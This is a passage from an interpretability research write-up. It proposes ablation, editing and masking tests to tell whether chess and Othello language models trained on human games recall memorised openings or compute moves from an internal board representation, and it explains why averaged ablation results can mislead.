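| Remove e2 and g2 | Still predicts f1b5 | No effect, since nothing matches | Can't tell whether f1b5 or f1g2 is legal |
| Hide e2e4 | Loses the match and the whole prediction | No effect | Only moves that depend on e2e4 become doubtful |
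| Swap the four squares | Still predicts f1b5 | No effect | f1b5 becomes less likely and f1g2 more likely |
| Put the pawn back on e2 | Still predicts f1b5 | No effect | f1b5 becomes less likely |

These predictions assume that lookup stores the next move directly. A network could instead store the board that results from an opening and compute its moves from that board. Removing, swapping or editing squares would then have the same effect as in a model that tracks the board. Hiding an early move would better distinguish the two, because the entire stored board should become unavailable, not just the squares that the move affected. A probe could check this one square at a time.

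Move-sequence statistics would also complicate the results. A model that relied on the last three plies would keep predicting f1b5 in all four tests. It would also predict f1b5 after g2g3, so the tester should first check that the model predicts correctly on both boards.

### Which tests exist for human-game models?

Karvonen, and separately Davis and colleagues, edited the internal board representation of chess models trained on Lichess games. Neither study separates known lines from new ones, so the fourth test has only partly been done. Karvonen's deletion also resembles the removal test, but subtracting the vector for "pawn on c2" pushes the model towards a different board, whereas a removal should leave it without information about c2.

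Nobody appears to have run the other three tests on a chess or Othello model trained on human games, including in work from 2025 and 2026, though a small experiment could be easy to miss. Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to recent plies, but they trained a new model with that limit, so the model could adapt to it. Davis and Sukthankar (2024) classified the attention heads in Toshniwal and colleagues' chess model, which was trained on human games, so their classification could help a researcher choose which heads to block.

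The 2025 and 2026 Othello studies closest to these tests mostly use models trained on random games. Singh and colleagues describe how such models first update the board and then use it to find legal moves. We can't assume this also holds for human openings, where recalling the reply is often quicker and more accurate than working it out. For test positions away from known lines, researchers could use the random chess games that Walker and Lyons published alongside their human games.

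### When both routes operate at once

Training gives a human-game model a reason to learn both methods. Recalling a known line tells it which move people prefer, and the board tells it which moves are legal once the line ends. A transformer doesn't have to choose between them, because each layer adds its output to the activations and the contributions add up. In a simple version, the score of a move m is

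z(m) = R(m, x) + B(m, S),

where R comes from recalling the prefix x and B from the board S. Suppose recall gives 6 to f1b5 and 2 to b1c3, and the board adds 4 to a legal move and subtracts 4 from an illegal one.

| Condition | f1b5 | b1c3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | f1b5 |
| Board removed | 6 | 2 | f1b5 |
| Board edited to put a pawn on e2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | b1c3 |

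In the same model and on the same prefix, removing the board representation suggests that the model doesn't need it, while editing the representation suggests that it controls the model's moves. Recording the change in each move's score would show the contributions of both the board representation and the shortcut, whereas recording only the top prediction hides one of them.

Even the Othello model trained on random games may predict legal moves in two ways, with and without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Yet when they edited its board representation after ply 30, its errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model may have several circuits, or may make a simple prediction first and use the board to improve it in later layers.

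The average effect of an ablation can be misleading because it depends on how many of the test positions follow known lines. Suppose removing the model's board representation lowers its legal-move rate by 2 percentage points on known lines and by 40 elsewhere. In whole games where 16% of plies follow a known line, the average drop is 34 points. In a test of early positions where 90% follow one, the average drop is only 6 points. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that the model hardly uses its board representation, while one who ran the first would conclude that the model depends on it.

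Reporting results by ply is not enough to isolate the effect of memorisation, because early positions are simpler as well as more familiar. Researchers would need to compare prefixes of the same length that occur often, rarely or never in the training games. At ply 12, for example, they could make the same edit after prefixes that occur a thousand times and after prefixes that never occur, choosing positions with similar numbers of captures and moved pieces. If, at every reasonable edit strength, the edit changed the prediction much less often after the familiar prefixes, the likely reason would be that the model was recalling memorised openings.
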